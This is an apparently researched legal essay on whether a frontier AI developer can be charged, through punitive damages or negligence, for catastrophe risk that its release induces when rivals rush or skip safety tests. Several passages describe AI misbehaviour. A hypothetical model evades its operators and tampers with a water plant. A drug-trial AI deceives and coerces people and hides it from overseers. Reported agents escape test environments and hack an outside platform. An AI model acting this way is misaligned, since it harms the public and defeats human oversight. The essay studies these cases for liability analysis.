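# When one AI release speeds up competitors: can the added risk be charged to the firm that released?

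## Background: how one firm's release can add risk through its rivals

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and they watch one another closely. When one releases a new model, the others may respond by moving faster or taking fewer precautions, for example by launching sooner, testing less or spending more on their next model. This is called race acceleration. If it raises the chance of a catastrophe, someone has to decide whether to attribute the added risk to the firm that released the model or only to the rivals that responded.

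Suppose Firm A releases a model in March. Firm B responds by moving its own model's launch from August to June, and skips a round of tests for deceptive behaviour to meet the new date. In the autumn, B's model evades its operators and interferes with the controls of a water-treatment plant. Engineers stop it within the hour. Some people fall ill and, judging by the logs, thousands could easily have fallen ill.

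A's own model hurt nobody, but A's release made the autumn more dangerous if B launched in June because of it and the tests B dropped had a fair chance of catching the fault. If B had meant to launch in June all along, or the tests would have missed the fault anyway, A added no danger. Induced risk is the added chance of catastrophe that comes only through rivals' responses to a release. A's own risk is the added chance of catastrophe from A's own model and research. A can have a very low own risk and a high induced risk, or the reverse.

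### Corner-cutting and early arrival

Induced risk can arise in two ways, and they call for different evidence.

One is corner-cutting, where the rival builds the model it was going to build but tests it less, guards it less or ships it before fixing the known faults. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar "contagion effect", in which competitive pressure may let one company's irresponsible practices weaken other companies' incentives to behave responsibly. The paper offers this as a possibility, without data. It also starts from an irresponsible firm, whereas in the case above A may have tested its model very carefully and still have frightened B into rushing.

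A release can also add risk by making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Suppose B keeps every test but, after seeing A's model, buys more computing power and starts its next training run at once. Other firms do the same. Each model is tested as well as before, but the industry reaches dangerous capabilities some months sooner, so researchers have had less time to work out how to control such systems. The economist Li Gan models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) using a hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur if it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. In the model, the hazard comes both from having a system of a given capability in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge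 that lowers the hazard from both at every later level of capability.

With the numbers Gan chose, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at all later levels to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. If an industry reaches a given level two months early while safety research continues at its usual monthly rate, the hazard at that level is therefore roughly 19 percent higher, before counting any extra danger from the faster pace itself. Gan says these figures are a scenario, not estimates of catastrophe risk, so an expert witness could use them to show how the mechanism works but not to prove how large the effect is.

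The same model contains a defence for the releasing firm. Slower development means more safety knowledge at each capability level, but also more months exposed to whatever danger the systems at that level already pose. Delay reduces risk only if the first effect is larger. If calendar time produced no safety knowledge, going slower would only lengthen the exposure. Showing that A made everybody faster is therefore not enough to establish that A made everybody less safe. Anyone who argues that early arrival added risk also has to show that the lost months would have been used to improve safety knowledge.

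Corner-cutting also leaves behind a cancelled test, an email about a launch date, a particular model and perhaps a particular injured person, while early arrival leaves very little of that sort. If a catastrophe comes, it may come from a firm that never reacted to A and was only working in a field where everybody had less time.

Neither kind of risk appears in the releasing firm's accounts. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up keeps the commercial reward of being early, while much of the extra danger falls on the other labs. Economists call a cost borne by people outside the decision a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make the firm pay for it.

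### Why the question has money attached

Ordinary damages cannot do that for a catastrophe. A court can take what a firm owns, and the firm's insurer will pay up to the limit of the policy. Beyond that, victims get nothing, and after the worst outcomes nobody is left to sue. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said the largest current insurance policies cover around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a loss of about $20 billion. An uninsurable risk is a possible harm too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for afterwards. A firm that expects to pay only ordinary damages has no financial reason to care how far the harm might exceed what it can pay.

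Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond compensation to punish or deter. He first set out the proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes harm small enough for the developer to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe as well as the actual harm.

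*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial that has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensation. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. Punitive damages are therefore 0.2 percent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that gives each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

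A companion post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total expected uninsurable harm "arising from the defendant's conduct", which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation and CT is the total expected compensable harm, and CP / CT is one hundredth in the example. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms. Weil sets N at what a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have estimated at the time of the wrongful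 act.

The punitive award depends on N, which is calculated for one firm. Suppose A had run the drug trial, and an expert estimated the induced risk from A's release, through B and the others, at a further 0.1 percent. Counting it would raise N from $2 billion to $3 billion and each participant's punitive award from $20 million to $30 million. To apply the formula, a court must determine how much risk A added and whether risk passing through rivals counts as A's.

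Two kinds of lawsuit could bring induced risk before a court. The people made ill at the water plant might sue B and name A as a second defendant, and would then have to connect A's release to their injuries. Or people injured directly by A's own model might sue A alone, with induced risk counted only as part of N. The second suit looks easier but fits Weil's reasoning badly, because he would impose punitive damages where the precautions that prevent the small harm also tend to prevent the large one. Better safeguards on A's drug-trial system would have protected the participants without slowing B. Only a later release, or none, would have reduced both the harm to participants and the induced risk.

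Weil does not think a court could make the releasing firm pay in the first kind of suit. In his *Centerpiece* essay, he imagines Meta publishing a model, Chinese labs learning from it, OpenAI hurrying in response, and an OpenAI system then causing harm. He writes that holding Meta liable for that harm is "just not plausible". *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) says that holding a lab responsible for harms downstream of such a race would be neither appropriate nor feasible. *Your AI Breaks It?* repeats the point for general readers, while granting that the release in his example "materially increased the risk" of the harm. His view deserves weight because he is the scholar most hopeful about using liability against AI risk. But each time he states the conclusion in a few lines and cites no case law. His example also involves a long causal chain, from published weights through lagging foreign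 labs to a leading lab under pressure. The chain is much shorter when a product launch makes a direct competitor rewrite its schedule the same week. He also does not say whether N should exclude induced risk in a suit over the releasing firm's own accident.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects to the proposal on other grounds. Trout argues that it is unprecedented, that it may violate constitutional due process, and that small harms correlated with the uninsurable ones may be hard to find. Trout adds that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and vary widely, giving developers such a noisy signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers. Weil admits that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness and that courts resist awards at a high multiple of compensatory damages, but he answers that state courts and legislatures can change the rules. He also argues that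 any policy on AI risk needs some estimate of the size of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of making that estimate after seeing a system fail. In the AXRP interview he adds that juries need only be roughly right, as long as they do not consistently err in one direction.

That last reply is weaker for induced risk than for own risk. When A's system fails, a jury can learn something from the failure about how dangerous the system was, but nothing about what B would have done if A had waited.

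Weil also concedes that the scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. According to *Your AI Breaks It?*, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. If the largest insurable sum is $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion. For induced risk, the near misses will mostly involve rivals' models, so a firm that sets the pace and has no accidents of its own would pay nothing unless it could be held liable for its rivals' near misses.

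Some proposals would avoid the need to trace which firm's release sped up which rival. Trout would require developers to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, with risk estimates drawn from surveys of experts. Someone would still have to decide whether the fee covers the risk that a firm's releases add through its rivals. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes "shared residual liability", under which each firm bears part of the cost of its peers' catastrophic failures. A firm that held back could then have to pay for the results of a race among its peers, unless each firm's share depended on its conduct.

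### Negligence and strict liability

Weil's proposal would work within tort law, which lets an injured person sue over a wrong other than a breach of contract. The main tort claim is negligence, which requires the plaintiff (the person suing) to prove five things against the defendant. Each looks different when the defendant is A but B's model did the harm.

The defendant must have owed a duty of care. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, owed to everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The defendant must also have breached that duty. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan (2026) quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, jurors ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In A's case, they would ask whether it was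 careless to release this model at that time and in that way.

The plaintiff must next show factual cause, which requires that without the wrong, the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely or later. Ramakrishnan stresses that the breach itself, meaning the part of the defendant's conduct that made it unreasonably risky, must have caused the injury. Suppose A's fault was to skip an internal safety review. If B would have reacted the same way to a fully reviewed model released on the same day, the claim fails at this step, because skipping the review did not affect B's reaction.

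Scope of liability, called "proximate cause" in older cases, is the legal limit on which consequences of a wrong the wrongdoer is responsible for. Courts commonly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and they sometimes treat another party's later decision as a superseding cause, which ends the first party's responsibility. Finally, there must be harm, which in negligence mostly means injury to people or damage to property. A risk that never hurts anyone gives nobody a claim, so Weil has to attach his charge for catastrophic risk to some smaller injury that did occur.

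Strict liability does not require a breach of duty. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the resulting harm even after taking every reasonable precaution, because the activity is abnormally dangerous. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally quite hesitant to add new activities to this category, and Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

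Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence where the possible harm exceeds what a firm owns. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, a jury might find it not liable if it had made the safer choice, which gives it a reason to be careful. Weil's punitive damages are meant to give it a similar reason by making it pay for the larger risk before a disaster happens.

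For induced risk, strict liability would spare the plaintiff only from proving that A's release was careless. The plaintiff would still have to prove factual cause and scope of liability, which are the hard parts when the harm depends on someone else's decision. A could also argue that strict liability covers only the dangers that make an activity abnormally dangerous, and that a competitor's haste is not one of them.

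### The order of the questions

The argument takes the elements in roughly the order a court would. The first question is whether the release was a wrong or only competition, because under negligence a firm that did nothing careless owes nothing, however strongly its rivals reacted. The next questions, both factual, are whether and how much the release changed what rivals did, and how much risk of catastrophe that change added. After these come the legal limits, which depend on whether the rivals' own free choice cuts off the releasing firm's responsibility and on what that firm could have foreseen. The conclusions can then be checked against other areas of law that have rules on whether competitors' responses count. Only after that does it make sense to divide the risk among the firms and calculate an award.

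These are steps in an argument, not settled law for AI. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is legally responsible for risk that its release led rivals to create. A judge might take the steps in a different order or stop at the first. Support for each step has to come from analogous cases, economic models and the record of what AI companies have done.

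## Was the release a wrong, or only competition?

A plaintiff who wants to charge Firm A with induced risk must either show that A was at fault in releasing or argue for strict liability. Both arguments depend on the kind of release, so it helps to compare three versions of A's March launch.

In the careful release, A tests its model thoroughly and fixes the faults it finds before launching. The model is better than anything B sells. In the under-tested release, A drops two months of safety tests to launch in March instead of May. In the provocative release, A completes its tests but chooses its launch date and advertising to force B to respond. It launches the day before B's annual conference and tells B's largest customers that B will have nothing comparable before winter.

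### The three releases under negligence

A plaintiff has little evidence that A was careless in the careful release. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a breach of a safety statute or of the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and A has breached neither. Compliance is not a complete defence, though, so the plaintiff can still argue that a reasonable firm would have expected B's reaction, counted it among the dangers of launching in March, and waited.

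Judges often say that reasonable care requires a firm to take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose waiting until May would have cost A $400 million in profit and avoided a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A was then negligent to launch in March, even though the model itself had no defect. But if the wait would also have deprived A's customers of $800 million in benefits, its total cost would have been $1.2 billion, and launching was reasonable. These figures are invented, but a real jury would have little better to go on. Waiting also prevents harm only if B would have reacted less badly in May than in March. A court that allowed this comparison would be asking jurors to decide how fast an industry should move, and most judges would probably refuse to do that.

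The under-tested release is a breach of duty on any view, but factual cause is harder to show, since B may have known nothing about A's tests. The best way to connect the breach to B's conduct is through timing. If the tests would have delayed the launch from March to May, skipping them put B under pressure two months earlier, and A's carelessness caused whatever B did differently because of those two months. If A could have run the tests alongside its other work and still launched in March, skipping them made no difference to B.

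Imitation is another possible connection. B may learn that A dropped certain tests without suffering for it, and then drop the same ones. The carelessness itself then spreads, which is the contagion effect that van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. A would answer that firms test models to protect people from those models, not to set an example for competitors. That argument is about the scope of liability, and it comes up again once the facts are established.

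Racing also weakens the standard a jury would apply to A. If several firms have cut their testing to keep up, A can point to them as evidence of normal practice. A court may still find the whole industry careless, but the plaintiff then needs experts to explain what the industry should have been doing. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies.

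The provocative release is the hardest to classify. Companies time launches to spoil each other's announcements, and nobody calls that a tort. A's wish to make B respond doesn't change this if A expected only a price cut or concern on B's board. It would be different if A knew, say from engineers it had hired away from B, that B could meet an earlier date only by abandoning its tests for deceptive behaviour. A would then have pushed B towards conduct that A knew was dangerous to strangers, and a jury might call that careless or even reckless. The nearest precedent is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which California's highest court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest led a young listener to drive recklessly and kill another motorist.

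Proof would depend heavily on what A had written down. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that negligence liability can discourage developers from investigating or recording the risks of their models, because the records help plaintiffs later. Likewise, if internal forecasts of B's reaction could make an otherwise lawful launch wrongful, A's lawyers would tell its staff to stop writing them.

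### Strict liability and the careful release

Under strict liability it doesn't matter how well A tested, so A could in principle be liable for the careful release as well. Whether that would be desirable is part of Weil's wider disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues, which is mainly about the risk a developer itself creates.

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI development benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may abandon projects that would have done more good than harm. They think this danger is greater under strict liability than under negligence, though they also see advantages in strict liability and leave open the best mixture of the two. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only where the risks exceed the expected benefits. If developers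 are under-rewarded, he would have governments pay them through grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting them impose risks on other people. He adds that reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release something very dangerous.

Weil has the stronger argument on own risk. A firm that must pay for the danger of its own model has a reason to look for safety measures that no standard yet requires, or to go more slowly while it looks. But A cannot reduce induced risk by testing more, because B is reacting to how good A's model is. The better the model, the more B is likely to speed up, so strict liability for induced risk would fall most heavily on the best products, including those that are best because they are safest. The worry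 about innovation is therefore much stronger for induced risk than it was in the original debate.

Another argument against charging A is that B may already be liable. Suppose the law made B pay for the full expected harm of launching in June without its tests. B would then rush only if rushing was worth more to B than the danger it created. Charging A as well would count that danger twice, unless the court split the amount between them. On this view, the law should charge the firm that skipped its tests, not the firm whose release alarmed it. The argument is weaker when B cannot pay, is outside the court's jurisdiction, or causes a harm too large for anyone to pay for, and at least one of these is likely in a catastrophe. It also doesn't cover early arrival, for which no single rival can be made to pay.

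Existing doctrine would make the extension difficult anyway. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have sold or otherwise lost control of. A never controlled B's model. Product liability, which is partly strict, would not help either. The plaintiff would have to show that A's product was defective or lacked a warning, and a model that alarms a competitor because it performs well has neither problem. Courts have also usually held that software is not a product for this purpose unless it is part of a physical one.

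### Competition as a defence

American tort law lets a business take another's customers without paying for the loss, provided it avoids fraud, threats and similar methods. A would argue that this freedom should cover induced risk too, because every good product hurries competitors. If a carmaker launches a better car and a competitor skips crash tests to catch up, hardly anyone would expect the first carmaker to pay people injured in the competitor's cars. Liability would also have no natural stopping point. A's March launch was probably a response to a launch by Firm C, which had been responding to B, so a court that traced the pressure back might arrive at B again.

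A judge who agreed could protect A without a special rule for competition, by using any of several grounds on which courts already limit liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", which courts sometimes use to reject liability they think unfair. Judges have also limited liability for very large harms because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable.

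The plaintiff replies that the freedom to compete only stops B from suing A over lost sales. Society accepts those losses because customers gain what B loses, and B entered the market knowing that risk. The people made ill at the water plant were not in the market. They lost their health, which nobody else gained, and A's duty of care extends to strangers like them. A cannot use competition to excuse carelessness toward them, just as a company cannot excuse speeding delivery vans by saying that its competitors deliver quickly.

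This reply succeeds, but it shows only that A cannot excuse a careless release by saying that it was competing. It does not show that competing is itself careless, since the van driver in the comparison was speeding. For the careful release, the plaintiff can argue only that A should have waited for B's sake. For the under-tested release, the freedom to compete is no defence, and the remaining question is causation. Whether the provocative release was a wrong depends on what A knew about how B would respond.

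### How plaintiffs have used the race

Plaintiffs have begun to cite the AI race in their complaints, usually as a motive for the defendant's own conduct. In a copyright suit against Anthropic, Cognella (2026) describes a "generative AI arms race" whose participants are under immense pressure to build faster, to explain why Anthropic would have copied its works.

The most detailed example is the suit that the Florida Attorney General (2026) brought on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, strict product liability and public nuisance, which is a claim over harm to the public's health or comfort. Florida attributes many harms, including suicides and shootings, to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". The negligence count alleges that OpenAI failed to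 design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. These alleged failures all concern ChatGPT and the people it allegedly harmed, and Florida does not accuse OpenAI of making any other developer less careful.

Florida alleges that OpenAI cut testing of its GPT-4o model and rushed it out to beat a Google launch. This matches the running example, except that OpenAI is in B's position, as the firm that hurried. Florida blames only OpenAI, even though it alleges that Google's plans prompted the hurry. Google is not a defendant, and Florida does not suggest that it did anything wrong. One complaint is weak evidence of what courts would accept, but it fits the ordinary intuition that the person who skips the tests is the one at fault.

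Two other passages come closer to induced risk. Florida alleges that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to a proposal for avoiding an international arms race by suggesting that the company play world powers off against each other, perhaps through a bidding war. If this were true and OpenAI had acted on it, it would resemble the provocative release, with governments in place of rival firms. Florida uses the story, which the complaint takes from a magazine article quoting a former adviser, only to show a callous attitude. Florida also alleges that Altman agreed to a provision under which OpenAI would help any project that achieved artificial general intelligence, even a competitor's, and that the provision disappeared as a deal with Microsoft was closing. Such a provision is a promise to stop racing at a certain point, and a future plaintiff might argue that breaking it wronged the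 public. Florida pleads it as an example of Altman's dishonesty.

Florida's case has not yet reached any of these questions. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in mid-September that a federal judge had returned it to the state system. On 28 September, Florida filed a further request in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026), asking the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). That request was still pending on 13 November (Reuters, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models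 unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. Their pleading, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, relies on a California statute that, despite its name, covers unlawful business practices generally and does not require harm to a competitor. The complaint opens with a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform. The nonprofits then argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control such systems, quoting the companies' own leaders on the danger. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

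Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog report, lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could bring about a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that might slip out of their makers' hands

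Hurrying a competitor is not on the list. A lawyer might argue that a model could bring about a catastrophe if its release makes other firms careless, but the more natural reading is that the model itself must be dangerous. The nonprofits don't need this argument. They want a court order that would stop all five developers together, so it doesn't matter who sped up whom. Someone suing one developer for money would find it harder to avoid that question. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

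Neither case offers a way to hold one developer responsible for another's haste, but both may still help a later plaintiff because they collect executives' statements about how dangerous the technology is.

### Racing, agreeing not to race, and slowing down alone

These plaintiffs want the companies to slow down, but others are suing them for allegedly agreeing to do so. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to cooperate in slowing AI progress and strengthening safety measures. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument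 that an agreement to progress more slowly than they would under competition reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. The subscribers describe it as a public deal to "pace the frontier", as quoted in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they say the coordination began some months before the September statements.

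Amodei anticipated this problem and in the essay asked the US government to mediate discussions between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not think it had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. The subscribers can present that answer as acceptance of an offer, while OpenAI can present it as a description of what it already meant to do. The difference matters because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade but does not cover a company that sets its schedule on its own.

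If the subscribers prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, and struck the ban down. The AI companies could argue that joint safety standards differ from a ban on bidding, but that argument would be hard to make for an agreement whose whole purpose was to slow progress.

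In general, a firm that only has to avoid careless releases can do so without an agreement with competitors. In the second half of September, subscribers sued OpenAI for agreeing with competitors to slow down, and Florida asked a judge to stop it from developing models without outside oversight. OpenAI could satisfy both demands, though they can look hard to reconcile from inside a company, because Florida objects to inadequate testing and the subscribers object to the agreement. It could test each model for as long as needed and choose its launch dates without consulting anyone.

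A would face this bind if courts treated its careful release as a wrong. It would then owe money for launching a sound product that alarmed B, and extra testing would not reduce the amount. A could avoid this only by waiting, while B carried on and perhaps took the lead. The obvious way out would be to ask B to wait too, which antitrust law forbids. This is a strong reason to require some fault in A's release beyond its effect on rivals.

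A firm that slows down on its own should escape both kinds of suit, but it has to be careful how it explains the decision. Companies do not break section 1 merely by watching each other and slowing down at the same time. Plaintiffs can, however, use parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement when other facts also suggest one, such as a public invitation that competitors accept within hours. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure environment. After Florida's filing, a company spokesman said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. The subscribers may argue that OpenAI was carrying out the bargain of 12 September. OpenAI has a good answer because, unlike a promise to pause for as long as its rivals do, its stated reason concerns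 its own systems and would apply even if every competitor kept training.

In tort, A cannot have provoked anyone with a model it has not released, though it remains answerable for earlier launches. Pausing may not reduce the total danger, because B might see the pause as a chance to take the lead and hurry. No court would call the pause a wrong, even if it increased the risk in the same way a launch might.

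A government could remove much of the difficulty by setting common rules or permitting limited coordination. Two years before the September statements, Weil suggested antitrust exemptions as one way to calm races between developers. Even the subscribers do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-making companies. President Trump, however, has rejected the calls for regulation.

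## Showing that the release changed what rivals did, and by how much

Even if a court finds that A's March launch was careless, the plaintiff still has to show that B behaved differently because of it. Writers on AI risk often take this for granted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse, because racing firms feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately. That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but a court needs to know whether it was true of one rival after one release. It also needs to know how much B's behavior changed, since it matters a great deal whether B brought its launch forward by three days or three months.

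### What a plaintiff would need from the rival's files

In the running example, four documents from B's files would settle most of the question: the schedule from before A's launch, with B's model due in August; the later schedule, with the June date; a message giving A's launch as the reason for the change; and a list of the tests B dropped. The public almost never sees the earlier schedule, and without it nobody can tell whether a launch moved.

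Relying on that schedule can understate A's effect, because software projects often run late. If B's last five models each came out about a month after the planned date, B would probably have launched in September without A, and A's release brought B's launch forward by three months instead of two.

Outsiders know about such papers mostly through journalists. A newspaper story about an internal memo helps a plaintiff plead a case, but it is hearsay, and a court will not normally accept it as proof at trial. A court is more likely to admit the memo itself. The federal rules of evidence make a hearsay exception for statements of a person's motive, intent or plan at the time, so a message in which B's chief executive tells staff that they are moving to June because of A would probably be admissible against A. Statements B's executives make after the lawsuit begins deserve less weight, because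 a co-defendant who blames A may hope to pay a smaller share of the damages.

### Five episodes

| Competitor's launch or event | Rival's response | Launch date | Testing or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google opens Bard to the public, 21 March 2023 | Probably earlier, by an unknown amount | Looser, according to press reports |
| Google's developer conference, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, 13 May | Allegedly earlier by months | Allegedly cut to a week; OpenAI denies cutting corners |
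| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI promises earlier releases | No demonstrated change | No demonstrated change |
| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, 11 December | Reportedly earlier, by 20 days at most | No demonstrated change |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September 2026 | OpenAI cancels an October launch the same day | Later | OpenAI ran the tests and acted on the results |

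Three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red" (*A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*, 2022). Google had reassigned staff, including some from its trust and safety department, to help develop and release AI products. In January 2023, Grant described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing the technology and create a "green lane" for faster reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Davey Alba and Julia Love later reported in Bloomberg that a senior manager had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team wrote that Bard was not ready (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees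 Say*, 2023). The manager replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent it to senior executives, who approved a limited experimental launch.

This is the best public evidence of a rival becoming less careful, because Google apparently planned to accept more risk and then did so. It is weaker evidence of how much ChatGPT's release changed what Google did. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, so Bard would probably have come later without ChatGPT. Nobody outside Google knows how much later.

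It is also unclear whose release Google was responding to. Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard, and Google may have feared Microsoft as much as OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". A plaintiff suing Microsoft could use that remark to argue that the launch was provocative. Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that some OpenAI executives had also been in a hurry to release ChatGPT because they feared that other companies would release chatbots first.

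In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine are suing over his death by suicide at sixteen, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. They say OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week as a result. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that safety staff felt pressed to finish a new testing procedure in about a week, and that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Florida has made a similar allegation, which adds little evidence if, as seems likely,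 it rests on the same press reports.

If the Raines prove what they allege, this will be the clearest case of a developer changing both its release date and its testing because of a competitor. It would still be an awkward precedent for holding the competitor responsible, because OpenAI was reacting to the date of Google's conference, before Google had released anything. Google holds the conference every May and announces the date well in advance. To make Google responsible, someone would have to argue that it should have cancelled the event or kept quiet about its plans, and neither the Raines nor Florida has a reason to argue that.

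DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. A week later, as technology shares fell sharply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, he had said that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3-mini, would arrive in a couple of weeks. It came out on schedule on 31 January, so its timing is not evidence that R1 sped OpenAI up. Altman did not say which other releases he meant or what their earlier dates had been. Unless OpenAI's internal schedule shows that it moved up another product, his post is evidence only of how he wanted OpenAI to be seen.

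Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to strong reviews. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo, reported by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, that declared a "code red". He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved its next model, GPT-5.2, forward from later in December. It came out on 11 December, so it was moved forward by at most 20 days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI moved people and money in response to Google, and it also shows that competition can delay some products while speeding up others.

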